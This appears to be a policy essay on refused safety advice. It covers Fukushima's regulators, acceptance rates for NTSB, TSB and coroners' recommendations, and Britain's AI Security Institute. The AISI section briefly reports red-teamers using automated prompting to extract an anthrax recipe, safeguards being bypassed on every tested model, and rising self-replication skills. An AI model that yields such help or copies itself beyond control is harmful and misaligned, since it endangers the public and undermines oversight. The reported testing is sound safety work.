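In early 2011 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion was preparing to add the Jogan earthquake to its evaluation. In February a NISA official warned TEPCO that NISA might have to issue instructions, depending on the contents of the new edition. On 3 March staff from TEPCO and two other utilities met the headquarters' secretariat and asked it to soften the draft, The Japan Times reported in *Tsunami alert softened days before 3/11* (2012). By 8 March officials had added a sentence saying that there was too little data to tell whether earthquakes like Jogan had happened repeatedly.

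This is the closest example in the case to suppression of advice. The added sentence may have been scientifically defensible, and the warning stayed in the draft. But the utilities asked for the sentence privately, and the document could have led NISA to act against them.

### Long power failures

The warnings about power failure did not depend on tsunami science. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling during a blackout, whatever the cause. In 1988 American regulators began requiring plants to show they could cope with a blackout for a set period. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission said in its 1990 design guide that designers did not need to consider a long blackout, because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the emergency generators.

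An NSC working group reviewed this position in the early 1990s and left it unchanged. According to Parliament's inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, the NSC told operators that they need not consider a blackout and then asked them to write the justification. In 1992 the industry ministry asked operators to plan for severe accidents, but only those that began inside the plant, and it left the measures voluntary.

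After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO. The parliamentary commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

### What the inquiries concluded

In its July 2012 report, the parliamentary commission called the accident manmade and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described their relationship as regulatory capture, in which operators used their greater expertise to delay or weaken new rules, while the regulators had committed themselves to the idea that the plants were already safe. It criticised NISA's position inside METI and recommended a new regulator independent of the operators, politicians and the ministries promoting nuclear power.

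In his introduction, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese habits of obedience and groupism, and wrote that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have acted the same way. If he was right, moving the regulator out of METI would achieve little on its own. But his explanation is hard to test, and it does not account for the engineers and scientists who did object.

The government's Investigation Committee put less weight on collusion. It stressed NISA's limited staff and expertise, the weakness of voluntary measures and the division of knowledge among specialists who rarely worked together. It found the government's decisions on preparing for tsunamis off Fukushima "reasonable to a certain extent" by ordinary administrative logic, because officials with limited money had concentrated on places with better evidence of danger. But it did not accept this as an excuse,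 and said the government should fund research wherever even a few seismologists warned of a risk.

Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency said in June 2011 that the tsunami hazard had been underestimated and that independent regulators were important (Kyodo News' *IAEA experts point to tsunami risks, regulatory body independence* (2011)). A private inquiry in 2012 drew attention to the companies' incentives. Because the companies were carrying out national policy, they could say that they had met the government's standards and that the rest was not their fault.

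Most of these inquiries finished before the evidence about TEPCO's meetings in 2008 and 2009 became public, in trials held between 2017 and 2019. That evidence shifts some of the blame from the regulator to the company.

### Would a separate regulator have acted?

The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) provides a partial test of whether the regulator's place inside the industry ministry (METI) explains its failures, because the NSC was separate from METI and did no better. It spent five years revising its earthquake guide through a subcommittee that had no tsunami specialist, and it also wrote the rule on blackouts.

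The science was also uncertain. Within days of the 2002 evaluation's release, a critic wrote to the chairman of the committee that produced it, according to papers published by the science ministry, MEXT (2026). The critic wanted the committee to state that the evaluation was much less certain than those for other coasts, and thought it dangerous to put such results straight into national hazard maps. The chairman replied that the committee knew of the problem and would consider how to express it. A separate regulator would have heard the same objections, and TEPCO would have used them.

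NISA also neglected advice that was cheap to follow and involved no disputed seismology, so uncertainty does not explain all of its inaction. In February 2009 another ministry recommended changes to the local emergency centres for nuclear accidents, whose buildings could not keep out radiation. NISA took no concrete steps to install air filters. In March 2011 staff had to abandon the centre near Fukushima Daiichi, partly because radiation levels inside were rising.

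What a regulator would have ordered also matters. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled, three to one, that the state was not liable to evacuees. The majority reasoned that a seawall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the real tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge thought the government could also have required watertight buildings.

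Evidence from another company supports the dissent. Japan Atomic Power fitted waterproof doors and barriers at its Tokai No. 2 plant between December 2008 and September 2009, for 33 million yen, or roughly $350,000. Okuyama argues that several such measures, combined with spare pumps and portable power supplies, would in most cases have stopped a flood from becoming a meltdown. A company could take these measures without first settling how high the wave would be.

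Separating NISA from METI would therefore probably not have been enough on its own. A regulator that could compel TEPCO to do the calculation in 2002, and to modify an old plant afterwards, would have had a much better chance. NISA had no power to require changes to an old plant, and it did not press its request for the calculation. Being part of METI may well have made it less willing to press, but no document described by the inquiries shows the METI officials who promoted nuclear power telling it to stop.

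### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the NSC. The government had planned an agency under the environment minister. The Liberal Democratic Party and Komeito, then in opposition, insisted on a commission attached to the environment ministry but free of the minister's control.

The NRA has five commissioners, and the law makes it hard to dismiss its chair during a five-year term. The NRA can make rules, license reactors, and order an operator to stop or modify a plant. It can also send recommendations to other ministries and require them to report how they responded. Existing plants must now meet new standards, and Parliament removed the aim of promoting nuclear power from the reactor law.

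The NRA has used these powers against the industry's interests. It gave operators five years to build backup control facilities in case of terrorist attack, and when many fell behind, it refused to extend the deadline, so a reactor at the Sendai plant had to shut down in 2020. After a TEPCO employee used a colleague's identity card to enter a control room at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the NRA's chairman promised strict treatment at a press conference (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2021). From 2021 until the end of 2023, the NRA barred TEPCO from running the plant. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time, Tsuruga No. 2, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

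Restarts have been slow. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and the fifteenth to restart under the new rules was TEPCO's own Kashiwazaki-Kariwa No. 6, in January 2026.

Critics quoted by the private Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident say some of the slowness has little safety value. Inspectors made one company chain down emergency power trucks to stop them falling over in an earthquake, although workers might then lose time unchaining them. Operators also avoided voluntary improvements because each one could start a new review. Eiji Hiraoka, a former deputy head of NISA, defended the NRA's firmness. He thought power companies still expected a regulator to give in if they lobbied hard enough.

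The NRA depends on operators for much of its data, as NISA did, and its independence has not ensured that this data is reliable. In January 2026 it suspended its review of Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant after finding that the company had selected earthquake data misleadingly in 2018. Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped* reported that the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called this "a fabrication" and said the review had to start again.

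### The dispute over reactor lifetimes

Reforms in 2012 limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. In 2022 the government wanted more nuclear power to secure energy supplies and cut carbon emissions. The industry ministry, METI, proposed not counting the time reactors had spent shut down for safety reviews, which would let some run more than 60 years after they first started.

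The NRA had said in 2020 that how long reactors could operate was a matter of energy policy and not for it to decide. It drafted new rules to go with METI's plan. Under those rules, it would check each reactor after 30 years and at least every ten years after that. Officials from its secretariat had discussed the change privately with METI in the summer of 2022, before the commissioners took it up.

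On 13 February 2023 the commissioners approved the rules by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against, saying that no new scientific finding had prompted the change and that it would not make reactors safer. He also objected that the longer a company took to pass its safety review, the older its reactor could be when it closed. Another commissioner voted in favour but complained that an outside deadline had rushed the commissioners.

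The majority's position is defensible, since the right age limit for a reactor depends on its condition, and regular inspections are a better guide to that than its age. Some parts also wear less while a reactor is idle. But others, such as cables and concrete, age regardless, so the NRA will have to judge old reactors with little experience from anywhere to guide it.

Parliament passed the change in May 2023, and it took full effect in June 2025. The NRA can still refuse to let an unsafe reactor run, but the limit on operating life has moved from the NRA's law to one that METI administers. Under the old limit, a reactor had to close after 60 years unless Parliament changed the law. Now, to close a reactor that METI has allowed to continue, the NRA has to show that the reactor fails NRA standards.

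## How often safety recommendations are accepted

Refused safety advice usually becomes well known only when people die. This is partly why the refusals before the Grenfell Tower, ValuJet, Imperial Sugar and Fukushima disasters are well known. The FAA's refusal to require child seats is little known because no single disaster followed it. Disaster inquiries therefore provide an unrepresentative sample of safety advice.

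Disaster inquiries can give an unrepresentative sample of how governments respond to safety recommendations. Suppose safety bodies make 1,000 recommendations and governments refuse 200. Four of the refusals precede a disaster that the recommendation might have prevented. A reader of the inquiries sees those four refusals but misses the 196 that had no visible consequence, along with any disasters that the 800 accepted recommendations prevented.

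The four disasters alone do not show that governments should have accepted all 200 refused recommendations. If each would have cost £50 million, accepting them all would have cost £10 billion, or £2.5 billion for each disaster prevented. That might be worth paying to stop a nuclear meltdown, but not a small factory fire. The rate of disasters after accepted advice also matters. If disasters followed 16 of the 800 accepted recommendations, the rate would be 2% in both groups, and these figures alone would not be evidence that refusal was more dangerous.

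Data on what happens after a recommendation are limited. The NTSB repeats a recommendation when the same problem turns up in a later investigation. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) studied all 187 aviation recommendations that the board issued from 2015 to 2019 and found that it had repeated 15 of them, or 8%. The problems behind most of the others probably did not cause another accident serious enough for the board to raise them again.

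### Acceptance and reply rates

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives an acceptance rate for recommendations across all forms of transport since 1967, and Roggow followed one group of aviation recommendations until January 2025. Canada's Transportation Safety Board, the TSB (2026), publishes a rate based on its own ratings of the responses it receives. In England and Wales, coroners must report dangers that could cause future deaths. Patient Safety Learning reports figures on the replies to these reports, taken from King's College London's Preventable Deaths Tracker.

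| Safety body and period | Counted out of | What counts as success | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, all transport, 1967–2025 | More than 13,000 closed recommendations | Recipient implemented the action | 82% | NTSB |
| NTSB, aviation, issued 2015–2019 | All 187 issued | Closed with acceptable action by January 2025 | 43% | Roggow |
| Canada's TSB, 1990–2026 | Responses to recommendations | Rated "Fully Satisfactory" | 84% | TSB |
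| Coroners, England and Wales, since 2013 | About 5,300 reports | Complete set of replies | 58% | Patient Safety Learning |

These rates measure different things, so ranking them would be a mistake. The NTSB's 82% leaves out recommendations that are still open. The board has issued more than 15,700 recommendations, and if every open one counted as a failure, the rate would be about 68%. Roggow's 43% counts open recommendations as failures. Recipients had completed acceptable action on 80 of the 187, and the board had closed 29 as unacceptable, but 69 were still open. If recipients eventually complete acceptable action on all 69, the rate will reach 80%.

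The acceptance rate at the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, depends heavily on whether open recommendations are counted. In 2025 the NTSB closed five recommendations to the FRA, all as acceptable, which gave the FRA a 100% success rate for closed recommendations. But the board was dissatisfied with the FRA's response to another 38 that remained open. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), reporters at the University of Maryland's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, examined the 81 recommendations that the board sent the FRA from 2015 through 2024. They found that the FRA had fully implemented five, or 6%, the lowest rate of any regulator in the Department of Transportation.

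The FRA told the reporters that it was acting or planning to act on more than 70% of its 102 open recommendations, and that the rest were generally infeasible or covered by existing rules. Some of the 81 were also recent, and closing a recommendation usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. But the other regulators face the same delay, so the delay does not explain why the FRA came last.

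The board has also published two different counts for 2025, though it states the same counting rule for both. Its annual report lists 113 acceptable closures and 12 unacceptable ones, a success rate of about 90%. Its website lists 67 and 9, a rate of about 88%.

### Partial and late action

Under the definitions in NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*, a recipient can satisfy a recommendation by taking a different action that meets the same objective. If the recipient persuades the board that the recommendation would not work, the board marks it "Reconsidered" and counts it as neither accepted nor refused in its annual figures.

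The NTSB has no category for partial action. For example, the US Coast Guard now tests some civilian staff for drugs after an accident but does not require alcohol tests, and in 2025 the NTSB closed its recommendation on testing and rated the response unacceptable. Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) has a middle rating, "Satisfactory in Part". In 2024–25 it reviewed 66 outstanding recommendations, rated 13 that way and closed nine as fully satisfactory (TSB, 2025).

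Very late action can still count as a full success. One of the nine recommendations that Canada's board closed dated from 2004. In the United States, Congress's auditors, the GAO, reported in *Aviation Safety* (1996) that the FAA generally agreed with safety recommendations but was slow to implement them. The NTSB can rate the response to an open recommendation as unacceptable because progress is slow, and still close the recommendation as acceptable once the work is done. In 2016 it asked the FAA to require charter and air-taxi companies to run formal programmes for managing safety risks. It repeated the request seven times and closed the recommendation as a success in August 2024, after the FAA issued the rule.

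The US National Transportation Safety Board first asked the Federal Railroad Administration in 1970 to study a system like positive train control, which automatically stops or slows a train when the driver makes a mistake. Railways finished installing positive train control on the required lines in 2020. By the board's count, more than 300 people died in the meantime in 154 accidents that the system could have prevented. An acceptance rate that doesn't show how long adoption took is therefore a poor guide to how well the advice protected people.

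### Replies to British coroners

The British figures measure replies rather than acceptance. A recipient has 56 days to answer, and Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) explains that the recipient can decline to act if it gives reasons. Eric Pickles answered the Lakanal House coroner in 53 days. His letter would count as a success on this measure, but the review he promised had not begun by the time of the Grenfell Tower fire.

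The reply rate is uncertain because the judiciary publishes most replies but not all of them, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. Some replies that appear to be missing may therefore have been sent. According to the tracker, 28% of reports had received no response and another 14% had received only partial responses. For ambulance services, Preventable Deaths Tracker's *Deaths in the NHS* (2024) gives rates of published replies from 35% in London to 67% in Yorkshire and on the south-east coast.

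The Chief Coroner's annual report gives a much lower figure. Only 16 reports from 2024 still had a reply outstanding, according to Clyde & Co, although coroners issue several hundred reports a year. Officials add a recipient to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) only after a coroner's office confirms that no reply has arrived, so the official count is more reliable on missing replies. Neither count shows what recipients did afterwards. The law firm TLT points out that coroners have no power to test a recipient's claim to have already fixed the problem.

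### The reasons recipients give for refusing

Cost comes up often in refusals but is far from the only reason. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues examined the NTSB's aviation recommendations since 2000, of which 1,396 went to the FAA. They found that the board closed nearly 25% of these as unacceptable or replaced them with new recommendations after a later crash. They also searched the letters about recommendations where the board rated the FAA's response unacceptable. At least 29 sets of letters mentioned cost–benefit analysis and 90 contained the word "cost". There were at most about 400 such recommendations by their count, so cost came up in at least a fifth. However, a letter can mention cost even when cost didn't decide the outcome.

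In 2025 the NTSB closed seven recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard after finding their responses unacceptable. Its summaries of those responses do not mention cost. In six of the seven cases, the recipient thought it had already done enough. For example, the board wanted the FAA to define "aerial work" in its regulations, because some operators used the vague term to claim an exemption from stricter rules. The FAA replied that its guidance to inspectors was sufficient. These responses may understate the role of cost, since an official who expects a new rule to fail a cost test has reason to argue that existing guidance is enough.

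### Whether burden-reduction rules lower the rate

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a burden-reduction rule on whether governments accept safety recommendations. The NTSB's long-run acceptance rate cannot show such an effect because it covers more than 13,000 closed recommendations, so recent changes barely move it. If the board closed 200 recommendations a year and the acceptance rate fell by 20 percentage points throughout a four-year presidency, the long-run rate would fall by only 1.2 points. The long-run rate was over 80% for 1967–1995, according to an earlier study that Roggow cites. It was almost 82% when the board had issued about 12,100 recommendations, according to AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, and it is 82% now.

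A burden-reduction rule would also affect only some recommendations. The 2017 two-for-one order covered significant regulatory actions, those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, according to Safety+Health's *AP report examines DOT's rulemaking process under Trump administration*. Many recommendations call for much smaller changes, such as a clearer maintenance manual. Only 36 of the 113 recommendations the NTSB closed as acceptable in 2025 were addressed to federal transport agencies or the Coast Guard. Most recipients of the rest, such as companies and trade associations, do not have to offset anything.

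A better study would take only recommendations that asked a regulator for a significant rule, and compare how many the regulator adopted within, say, five years before and after the order. The NTSB's public database has the dates, grades and letters needed for this. Roggow did not do such a study, but found that 21 of the 23 aviation recommendations issued in 2019, when the order was in force, had an acceptable status by January 2025. That is weak evidence against a large effect, because an acceptable status can include promises not yet kept, and because recipients had four years without the order, under President Biden, in which to act.

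### What happened to rules after the 2017 order

Brookings' *Where and why has agency rulemaking declined under Trump?* comes closest to a controlled comparison. Using a government database, it found that federal agencies issued far fewer rules in 2017 than in 2001, 2009 or 2016. Independent regulatory agencies did not have to follow the two-for-one order, but they cut back by a similar proportion to executive agencies, which suggests that the order did not cause most of the fall.

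This suggests that the change of president mattered more than the order itself. But the comparison is rough. It included fishing quotas alongside safety standards and did not separate rules required by statute from those agencies chose to make. Some agencies it classified as independent, such as the Small Business Administration, were subject to the order. President Trump also appointed new leaders at independent agencies, so those agencies were not an unaffected control group.

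Brookings' *How has Trump’s deregulatory order worked in practice?* examined the 39 major rules that agencies covered by the order issued between January 2017 and mid-July 2018. Eighteen were periodic updates, such as hunting seasons and passport fees, and most of the rest loosened, delayed or removed requirements. Only two were new regulations, and the analysis found that just one, an energy standard for walk-in coolers and freezers, imposed the kind of cost the order was meant to limit.

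Agencies removed fewer existing rules than official figures suggested. The Trump administration reported 22 deregulatory actions for every regulatory one in fiscal 2017, according to the Cato Institute's *Deregulation under Trump*. Of the 66 deregulatory actions on the official list, 24 were withdrawals or delays of Obama-era rules, some of which had never taken effect. The Obama administration had proposed another 22 of the actions. Only one of the 66 was a major rule. The main change was therefore that agencies stopped adding costly rules, and a safety body would notice this when it asked for one.

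Some direct evidence comes from transport safety. A 2018 Associated Press review, reported in CBS News' *Trump's deregulation push may be hurting new safety rules*, found that the Trump administration had repealed, withdrawn or delayed a dozen transport rules, many of which responded to accidents. One idea officials dropped was testing train and truck drivers for sleep apnoea, which can make people drowsy during the day. ISHN's *Rule delays are endangering train crews, passengers* reports that the NTSB, in its report on a 2017 derailment that killed three people in Washington state, again urged the FRA to bring a rail safety rule into force "without further delay".

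But the Associated Press did not compare these rules with those that stalled under other presidents. The FRA was slow without the order too. Congress gave the Department of Transportation until late 2012 to require railways to manage fatigue, but the FRA did not finish the rule until 2022. OSHA's combustible dust standard had also stalled for years before 2017.

The ten-for-one order has so far led to a similar list of small repeals at the Department of Transportation. The department announced 52 deregulatory actions in 2025, but 43 were only proposals. Sixteen came from the road safety regulator, and 12 of those would remove obsolete text from vehicle standards, according to Sidley's *Deregulatory Announcements at the U.S. Department of Transportation*.

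In December 2025 the FRA made a more substantial change through a waiver, which would not appear in a count of repealed rules. The waiver allowed participating railways to halve their weekly visual track inspections if they met other safety and reporting requirements. The industry's trade association had proposed relying more on automated inspection, arguing that it would improve safety and cut costs. The NTSB's view is that automated inspection should supplement human inspectors, not replace them. Murphy and colleagues report that more than two-thirds of the problems human inspectors look for are ones the technology is not designed to detect. It is better than people at finding others, such as rails that are slightly too far apart, so the net effect on safety is unclear.

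### Britain and Canada

No one appears to have done an equivalent before-and-after study of Britain's offset rules of 2011–2017. The published coroners' reports would be hard to use for one because they begin in July 2013, when the one-in, two-out rule was already in force. They also record whether ministers replied, but not whether they acted. The best British evidence is still what housing officials told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which shows how offsets delayed one review but not how often this happened elsewhere.

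Canada's one-for-one rule, which began in 2012, should have had less effect on safety advice because, like Britain's 25% target, it covers only administrative costs. The TSB's 84% figure combines 22 years before the rule with 14 years after it, so it cannot show whether the rate changed. In its latest annual review, the TSB closed no rail or marine recommendations and only one in aviation, according to The Safety Mag's *Transportation Safety Board flags 78 outstanding recommendations*. One slow year so long after the rule began is weak evidence that the rule was responsible.

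### Whether independent regulators do better

In the Brookings comparison, independent agencies cut their rulemaking in 2017 about as much as executive agencies did. The analysis suggests that the president's power to appoint their leaders was enough to slow them down. A regulator that ministers cannot direct may therefore be no freer to accept unwelcome safety advice. However, most of these independent agencies do not regulate physical safety, and a count of rules does not show whether accidents became more common.

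Whether independence reduces accidents is harder to measure, because countries choose their institutions for reasons connected with safety. Japan created an independent nuclear regulator in 2012, after a meltdown. If many countries did the same, a simple comparison would link independence with a worse accident record. If the countries that already took safety most seriously created independent regulators first, the comparison would exaggerate the benefits. Comparing Japan before and after 2012 would not solve the problem, because the new regulator arrived together with stricter standards and most reactors then stood idle for years.

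The Brookings analysis covers only one country, so differences between countries don't affect its results. It also compares each group of agencies with its own earlier output, which removes lasting differences between the groups, such as how many rules they normally issue. To study accidents in the same way, researchers would need to compare trends in countries that reformed their regulators with trends in similar countries that did not. Ideally, the reform would be imposed from outside, so that its timing did not depend on a recent disaster. Even then, nuclear power would have too few serious accidents for researchers to detect anything but a very large effect.

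Formal independence also cannot explain the differences within the Department of Transportation. The FRA and the department's other regulators answer to the same secretary and had to follow the same two-for-one order, yet the FRA had the worst record on NTSB recommendations. Murphy and colleagues blamed much of this on the rail industry's influence. The main trade association spent $69 million from 2008 through 2015 on lobbying that included positive train control, and Congress postponed the deadline for installing the technology with two months left. The association attributed the delay to the technology's scale and complexity.

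Researchers will find it harder to repeat the Brookings comparison for the ten-for-one order, because that order also covers independent regulatory agencies.

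## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. It mostly publishes test results rather than formal recommendations, so ministers have had little to accept or refuse. The NTSB, by contrast, can grade the FAA's replies because it sends the FAA formal recommendations.

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for companies that build AI models. It has not introduced those rules, and it has also promised economic growth from AI. In November 2026, AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might soon improve faster than people's ability to control it. He asked them to publish the warning.

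### How AISI tests models

In spring 2026, four AISI specialists tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI tells companies about the weaknesses its staff find, and the companies try to fix them, so a finding can improve safety without any action by a minister.

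Other tests measure what models can do. Staff score the models' answers to scientific questions, ask them to write laboratory instructions and set them tasks in simulated computer networks. AISI also runs trials with people. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts in one trial who had access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with AI would have.

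AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million in government funding. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million that year. But AISI can test models before release only under voluntary agreements with their developers.

### Test results instead of recommendations

Conservative ministers limited AISI's role when they founded it in November 2023. It was "not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Ministers expected its research to inform later rules, but they would decide themselves whether a test result called for a rule.

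AISI kept to this role in its first public review of its results, the trends report of December 2025. It had tested more than 30 models over two years and reported that:

- models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024;
- success in tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although AISI had no evidence of models trying this spontaneously;
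- its staff had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested.

The length of hacking task that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in less than five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At the earlier rate, tasks would become eight times as long over two years, while doubling every five months would make them about 28 times as long.

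AISI wrote that readers should not treat the trends report as a forecast. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the report was not "intended to make policy recommendations". The department also described "huge strides" in safeguards and a roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed to defeat them, though it acknowledged that every system was still vulnerable. AISI's own figure was narrower, comparing two models released six months apart and covering only certain kinds of harmful request.

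In April 2026, ministers responded to AISI's evidence without accepting or refusing any recommendation. Anthropic, an American developer, had announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test it, and published its findings six days after the announcement. Ministers then wrote to business leaders about the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks (WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026)). They advised businesses to protect themselves but put no new requirement on developers. AISI had not publicly recommended such a requirement, so nobody could record this as a refusal.

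AISI has good reasons to avoid recommendations. Companies might be less willing to share unreleased models with an organisation that campaigned for laws against their interests, and scientists can lose credibility if they appear to take sides in politics. But if AISI avoids them, the public can't tell whether its experts think the government is doing enough. The experts may give their views privately, as civil servants usually do. In the Grenfell case, officials' private advice came out only through a public inquiry.

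### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department.

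Kyle linked the change to the government's plan for benefiting from AI, arguing that the country had to reduce the risks to seize the opportunity. The founding document of 2023 already included the prediction that more people would adopt AI if it were safer, and AISI's research agenda begins with economic growth and then turns to security (AI Security Institute).

The renaming narrowed what AISI could advise on, since its original plans had included biased outputs. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute also saw AISI's partnership with a military laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. But Kyle kept the risk of models escaping human control within AISI's remit, and AISI continued some work on social effects, such as people's use of chatbots for emotional support.

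The department responsible for AISI was meanwhile seeking closer ties with the companies that AISI tests. In July 2025 it signed a non-binding partnership with OpenAI covering areas such as healthcare, education and national security. *Labour's OpenAI deal lacks transparency*, published in City AM, reported that critics were concerned the partnership might bypass independent oversight by bodies such as AISI.

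### The move to the Cabinet Office

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the science and technology department within days. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a new AI Taskforce in the Prime Minister's office would "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services.

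The Cabinet Office now both promotes AI and houses the people who test it for dangers, which looks like a dual mandate. The old department had combined the same tasks, so the move did not create the conflict. Unlike Japan's former nuclear regulator, AISI makes no regulatory decisions that a minister could influence. The danger is that ministers might discourage it from studying or publishing something awkward, though the published documents on the move contain no example of this.

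Experts disagreed about whether the change would help. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) saw it as an apparent signal that AI would be a high priority, but reported doubts about how it would work in practice. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now had responsibilities in two departments rather than the full support of one. Burnham also let him attend Cabinet for the first time.

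### The missing AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Hansen's *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*. Ministers repeated the commitment in the King's Speech that July and at a technology conference in June 2025. By September 2025 they had published neither a bill nor a consultation on one, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. The government had also promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one, as the campaign group ControlAI points out, but it hasn't done so.

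Hansen argues that Labour abandoned the manifesto pledge in favour of the Regulating for Growth Bill. Ministers could have introduced both, since the growth bill sets priorities for existing regulators, while the promised AI bill would have placed duties on a few developers. Their choice shows that they considered the growth bill more urgent in May 2026.

Ministers have given several reasons for their caution. In 2025 Kyle said Britain had to stay "nimble" and let companies deploy frontier AI safely without bureaucratic delay. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that the government was focusing mostly on spreading the use of AI (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)). Before meeting President Trump in September, Burnham described a "sweet spot" between doom-mongering and embracing AI without more guardrails (Nation.Cymru's *Burnham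 urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

That month the government also declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. It said a ban was not the "right approach", but that it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

None of these reasons mentions the government's target for cutting administrative burdens. The target would have been a weak obstacle, because a duty to submit models for testing would apply to a handful of companies, whose paperwork would barely affect the national total. Competitiveness is a more plausible explanation. MPs on the business committee cite estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to the economy each year, and ministers wanted American companies to invest in Britain.

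The same committee nevertheless concluded that Britain needed new laws. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised AISI's work but identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards. AISI has no legal right to see a model before release. Developers do not have to report dangerous incidents, and no public body has the power to stop a release. The committee made recommendations on each gap, so ministers now have formal proposals to answer, from MPs rather than AISI.

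### Losing access to American models

AISI's lack of a legal right to test models became a practical problem on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. It was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. American organisations had received access, and British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

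On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released more models that AISI had reportedly not seen. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports, citing Politico's sources, that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from foreign testers until American authorities had finished their own tests. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, which is consistent with that policy only if American authorities had finished testing the model first.

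The government responded mildly in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed to the Astra test and said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*). On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident about the next models but warned that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

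A British law could not by itself have solved this problem. The White House's request applied to companies under American jurisdiction, and they might have obeyed it even if Parliament had required them to submit their models. Britain could have responded by banning them from selling untested models there, but British businesses and public services would have gone without those models when ministers wanted them to use more AI.

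MPs also had trouble getting access to AISI. On 7 September the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. The committee had asked for a meeting in July and received no confirmation until that week. AISI then suggested a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." This may just have been poor scheduling at a busy time, but the committee said it needed AISI's evidence to finish an inquiry. AISI makes few formal recommendations, so such meetings are one of the few ways for MPs to learn what its experts think.

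### What AISI told the prime minister

On 30 November AISI published a letter to Burnham from its two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Its main subject was the use of AI to build more capable AI. The directors drew on AISI's three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) summarised their figures:

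| Company | Measure | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research tasks in which Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
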